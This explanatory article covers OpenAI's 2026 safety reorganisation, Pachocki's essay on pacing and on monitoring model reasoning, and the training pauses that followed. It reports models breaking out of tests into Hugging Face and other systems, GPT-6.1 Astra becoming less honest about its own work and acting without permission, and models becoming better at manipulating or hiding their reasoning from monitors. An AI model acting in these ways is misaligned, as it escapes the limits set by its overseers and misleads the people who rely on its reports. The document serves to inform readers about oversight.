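Pachocki now has less trust in monitoring models' written reasoning. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the separation between reasoning and supervised text is breaking down. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any. Mowshowitz objects that Pachocki leaves out changes in how OpenAI builds its models. Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which means that information passes through some of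 the network's layers more than once, so the model can do more work before it writes each word. If looping contributed to the problem, OpenAI's design choices are partly responsible. Pachocki hopes to improve monitoring by also tracking activity inside the network, but he expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

### Slowing down and staying ahead

Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a narrow window for using the best models to secure critical systems. He expects that some agents will later pursue their own objectives and bargain with, trick or blackmail people. AI could also help someone engineer a pathogen. He argues that protecting people against all this will take AI that is both powerful and aligned, but that the need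 for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, or standards a lab must meet before it continues. These standards would grow out of labs' own rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce them. In July he had also signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to Constantin.

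Yet he is directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", just as he believed that scaling was the only way to reach it and have some influence over the effects of AGI. He says he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers as a group.

Someone can consistently want everyone to slow down and believe that a lab that slows down alone only loses its influence. That belief explains why he wants outside enforcement. It fits less well with his promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, because a lab that thinks it has to stay at the frontier has a strong reason to decide that the time to hold back hasn't come yet.

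Kahn calls the argument circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. That criticism is slightly too hasty, since better defences are worth having if other people are going to build dangerous systems anyway. But the defences have to be aligned, and Pachocki spends most of the essay explaining why nobody can yet be sure they will be.

Mowshowitz considers the essay probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab, but notes that OpenAI's default plan is still to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement. He calls relying on an automated alignment researcher "the worst possible alignment plan", but concedes it may be the only one the world will accept. The plan requires people to trust alignment research from a system whose own alignment they can't fully check. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to make its promises about slowing or stopping binding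 under laws such as SB 53, California's AI safety law. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but doubted that every company would make them when necessary.

OpenAI's own figures show that slowing down is difficult even within one company. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%. Hundreds of projects compete for chips, so a limit on one model mostly speeds up work on the others. OpenAI can still stop some work when it chooses to, as it did when it paused reinforcement learning on its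 newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

Constantin reports that Altman reposted the essay and called it important. Altman's support matters more than most people's because the research organisation reports to him and he could turn Pachocki's views into company policy, but a repost commits him to very little. OpenAI has set March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher, while Pachocki does not give a date or a test for when scaling at full speed has to end.

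## Who is responsible for safety at OpenAI, and what has changed?

Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back its training if necessary, but other people run the teams that would have to find the evidence for stopping. Those teams have been part of Chen's research organisation since July 2026. Saachi Jain leads them and reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. Chen reports to Altman. In May 2025 Safety Systems still reported directly to Altman. OpenAI has closed three other safety teams since 2024, and press reports often confuse them.

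### Five teams with similar names

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to safely build AI smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, cites a Fortune report that the team never got that much. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

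The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, examined whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work elsewhere. He wrote that no leading lab, including OpenAI, was ready, but *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes him clarifying that he didn't think the company's leaders would disagree. He also objected to limits on what he could publish. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that a speaker at the trial of Musk's lawsuit said other teams were doing some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research.

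OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it had seven employees and that its purpose was to promote the company's mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it "Superalignment's successor", which makes it sound like a group of researchers trying to control advanced models, but closing it probably ended far less technical safety work than closing Superalignment did. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and announced his departure five months later.

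Safety Systems has lasted longer than OpenAI's other safety teams. Lilian Weng led it until she left in 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, succeeded her. His responsibilities grew at the end of 2025, when Andrea Vallone left. She had run the model policy team, which shapes how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that her team would answer to Heidecke until OpenAI replaced her.

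Preparedness has changed leaders most often. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then left the role in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that it had spread the work across several teams. In December Altman advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus shares. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Madry as the previous head and left out Candela. In early 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job.

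| Team | Task | Leaders | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Making AI smarter than people safe | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI | Miles Brundage | Dissolved in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Joshua Achiam | Dissolved in February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Making released models safe | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Part of research since July 2026 |
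| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | Work divided by subject under Jain; OpenAI says the team still exists |

### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 10 July 2026, the day after Simo announced she was giving up her job, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving too (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). In a memo that Zeff had seen, Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment. Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems.

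Chen wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner after training. In a statement to Wired, he said that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If they see a model only when it is nearly finished, they can object to the launch but can't do much to change the model.

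According to The Next Web, critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post on the blog aidatumpoint, likewise treats the chain of command as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. Under the 2025 structure, if Chen wanted to proceed and the head of Safety Systems objected, either could take the matter to Altman. Now everyone who might object works under Chen, and he can settle the disagreement before Altman hears of it.

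Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different dangers. Chen's is better for harm that a model does during training or testing, when a check before launch comes too late. For launches, the critics have the better argument, because the company has money at stake and somebody has to be willing to refuse. Glaese's background in alignment should help with the first problem, but it doesn't make her independent of Chen.

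OpenAI also lost experienced people around the time of the merger. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, they included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year, Axios reported in August.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this the next day, when a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

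Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added the denial to an article that had relied on the Financial Times, and pointed out that both accounts describe senior people handling separate subjects. The accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's description names the person in charge of all safety work but no head of Preparedness, so the newspaper seems closer to the truth about the structure. Neither side says that the assessments stopped, so "disbanded" is misleading if it suggests that they did.

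The statement also leaves Scandinaro's role unclear. OpenAI had hired him to lead this work about six months earlier, but its spokesperson did not mention him and said the subject leaders report to Jain. By late September, news reports were calling Jain head of safety systems, without the word "interim".

OpenAI had tried something similar in spring 2025, when it distributed Preparedness work across teams, but by December it was looking for a single head again. Specialists can probably assess biology or hacking better on their own. But as Constantin notes, no single team has a complete view of the risks, and a model with moderate abilities in two areas could be more dangerous than either assessment suggests. Jain now has to catch such cases while running the rest of Safety Systems.

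### Who can stop a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight". The framework did not name the group's members. According to Obsolete, Agarwal was chairing the group in April 2025, and the post rotates yearly.

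The board created its safety committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Under commitments OpenAI made to California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release. Safety staff have lost independence within the company, as critics say, but the committee is outside Chen's chain of command and can still overrule him. Its usefulness depends on what it hears, since outside directors rely largely on employees to tell them that something is wrong.

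### The July incident and the training pause

On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable model. OpenAI was testing them at the time. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models had also got into four other services.

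Chen later traced the known cases to a cluster of activity in May and June, which involved a few models and testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. The reorganisation can't have caused these failures, because they began before it. It became public eleven days before the announcement, when there was no public criticism of the incident for it to be a response to.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of models with a will of their own lets the company avoid responsibility. If so, the merger might have helped by putting safety staff in closer contact with the people running the tests, as Chen argues. But the New York Times reported that employees had warned executives, including Brockman, months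 earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly during training. If those warnings reached Brockman and little changed, poor coordination wasn't the whole problem, and a new reporting line doesn't make executives act on warnings.

In *When AI goes rogue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), the computer scientist James Mickens called OpenAI's explanation plausible and commended the company for publishing it, but said the public knew too few details to verify the timeline.

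OpenAI's next steps slowed its model releases and training. On 7 August it restricted Astra, as its framework required, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework.

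Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post lists the incident first among the developments that made the work urgent. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to give up some training time. It is weak evidence about the merger, because the rule that applied to Astra was more than a year old and would also have applied under Heidecke.

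One of the new procedures may matter more for independence than the reporting line. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run. As written, the procedure doesn't require anyone to persuade Chen first. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the parts of training it covers, so there will be pressure to relax it.

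### Chen's defence and a second pause

On 20 September, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, OpenAI's agents again reached the internet and accessed computers they weren't supposed to. OpenAI says its systems flagged the activity 15 minutes after it began, so detection seems to have worked far better than in the spring, even though containment failed. This was the first of these incidents that clearly happened under the new structure. The following weekend OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models.

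Chen defended the company in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 30 September under the headline "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the interview, in which Chen called the hacks accidents and said that OpenAI was disclosing everything responsibly. The company now treats training as insecure and monitors every run as well as its released models. It has moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training new models to safety, mainly monitoring.

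That transfer is the best evidence for putting research and safety under one person. Chen and Pachocki allocate the chips, and a separate safety department would have had to ask them for a share. But the same arrangement lets them take the chips back, and Superalignment's experience with its 20% is a reason to watch the new share once the scandal fades.

His account of the hacks is less convincing. He describes a single cluster of failures under procedures that OpenAI has abandoned, but the September incident was not part of that cluster. Australia's government also says that OpenAI took 84 days to report a breach of the national health-care system, which is hard to reconcile with responsible disclosure. OpenAI was still reviewing records of agent activity going back to January, so the list of cases may be incomplete.

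Chen also said that falling far behind the leading labs would be a "horrible strategy", and that OpenAI wanted to set a norm for the industry instead. Pachocki's reasoning is similar, but Chen's view has a more direct consequence because the safety teams report to him.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, an article for The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Jain told the newspaper that it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In a statement quoted by Beaumont (2026)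 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Beaumont's headline describes this as a delay and Zeff's as a cancellation. Cancellation fits better, because OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models instead, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

This is the strongest evidence against the critics. They expected safety staff inside research to find it harder to block a product, but within three months researchers' concerns had stopped one that was days or weeks from launch. However, the circumstances made stopping it unusually easy. OpenAI had just paused training for the second time, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that misleads customers about its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop the launch too, and the replacement arrived within about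 two months. It would be harder to block a model that customers love and that mainly endangers other people.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. An outside regulator would also make the dispute about Chen's chain of command less important. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, made a similar demand when he quit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

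OpenAI accepts part of this. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would do this with "safety cases", structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

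### Later safeguards and tests

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When its own staff use them, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. The company also says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to the document, but it is the company's own description of its practice, and the most useful check on it will be what happens in the next incident.

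OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes how the company checks the models themselves, using fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and after release, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI discusses the risk that a model may recognise a fixed test and behave differently elsewhere. Even good results would be hard to attribute to the July merger. OpenAI would have to run the same tests on models it built before the merger, and any improvement might still come from the extra monitoring or a better training method.
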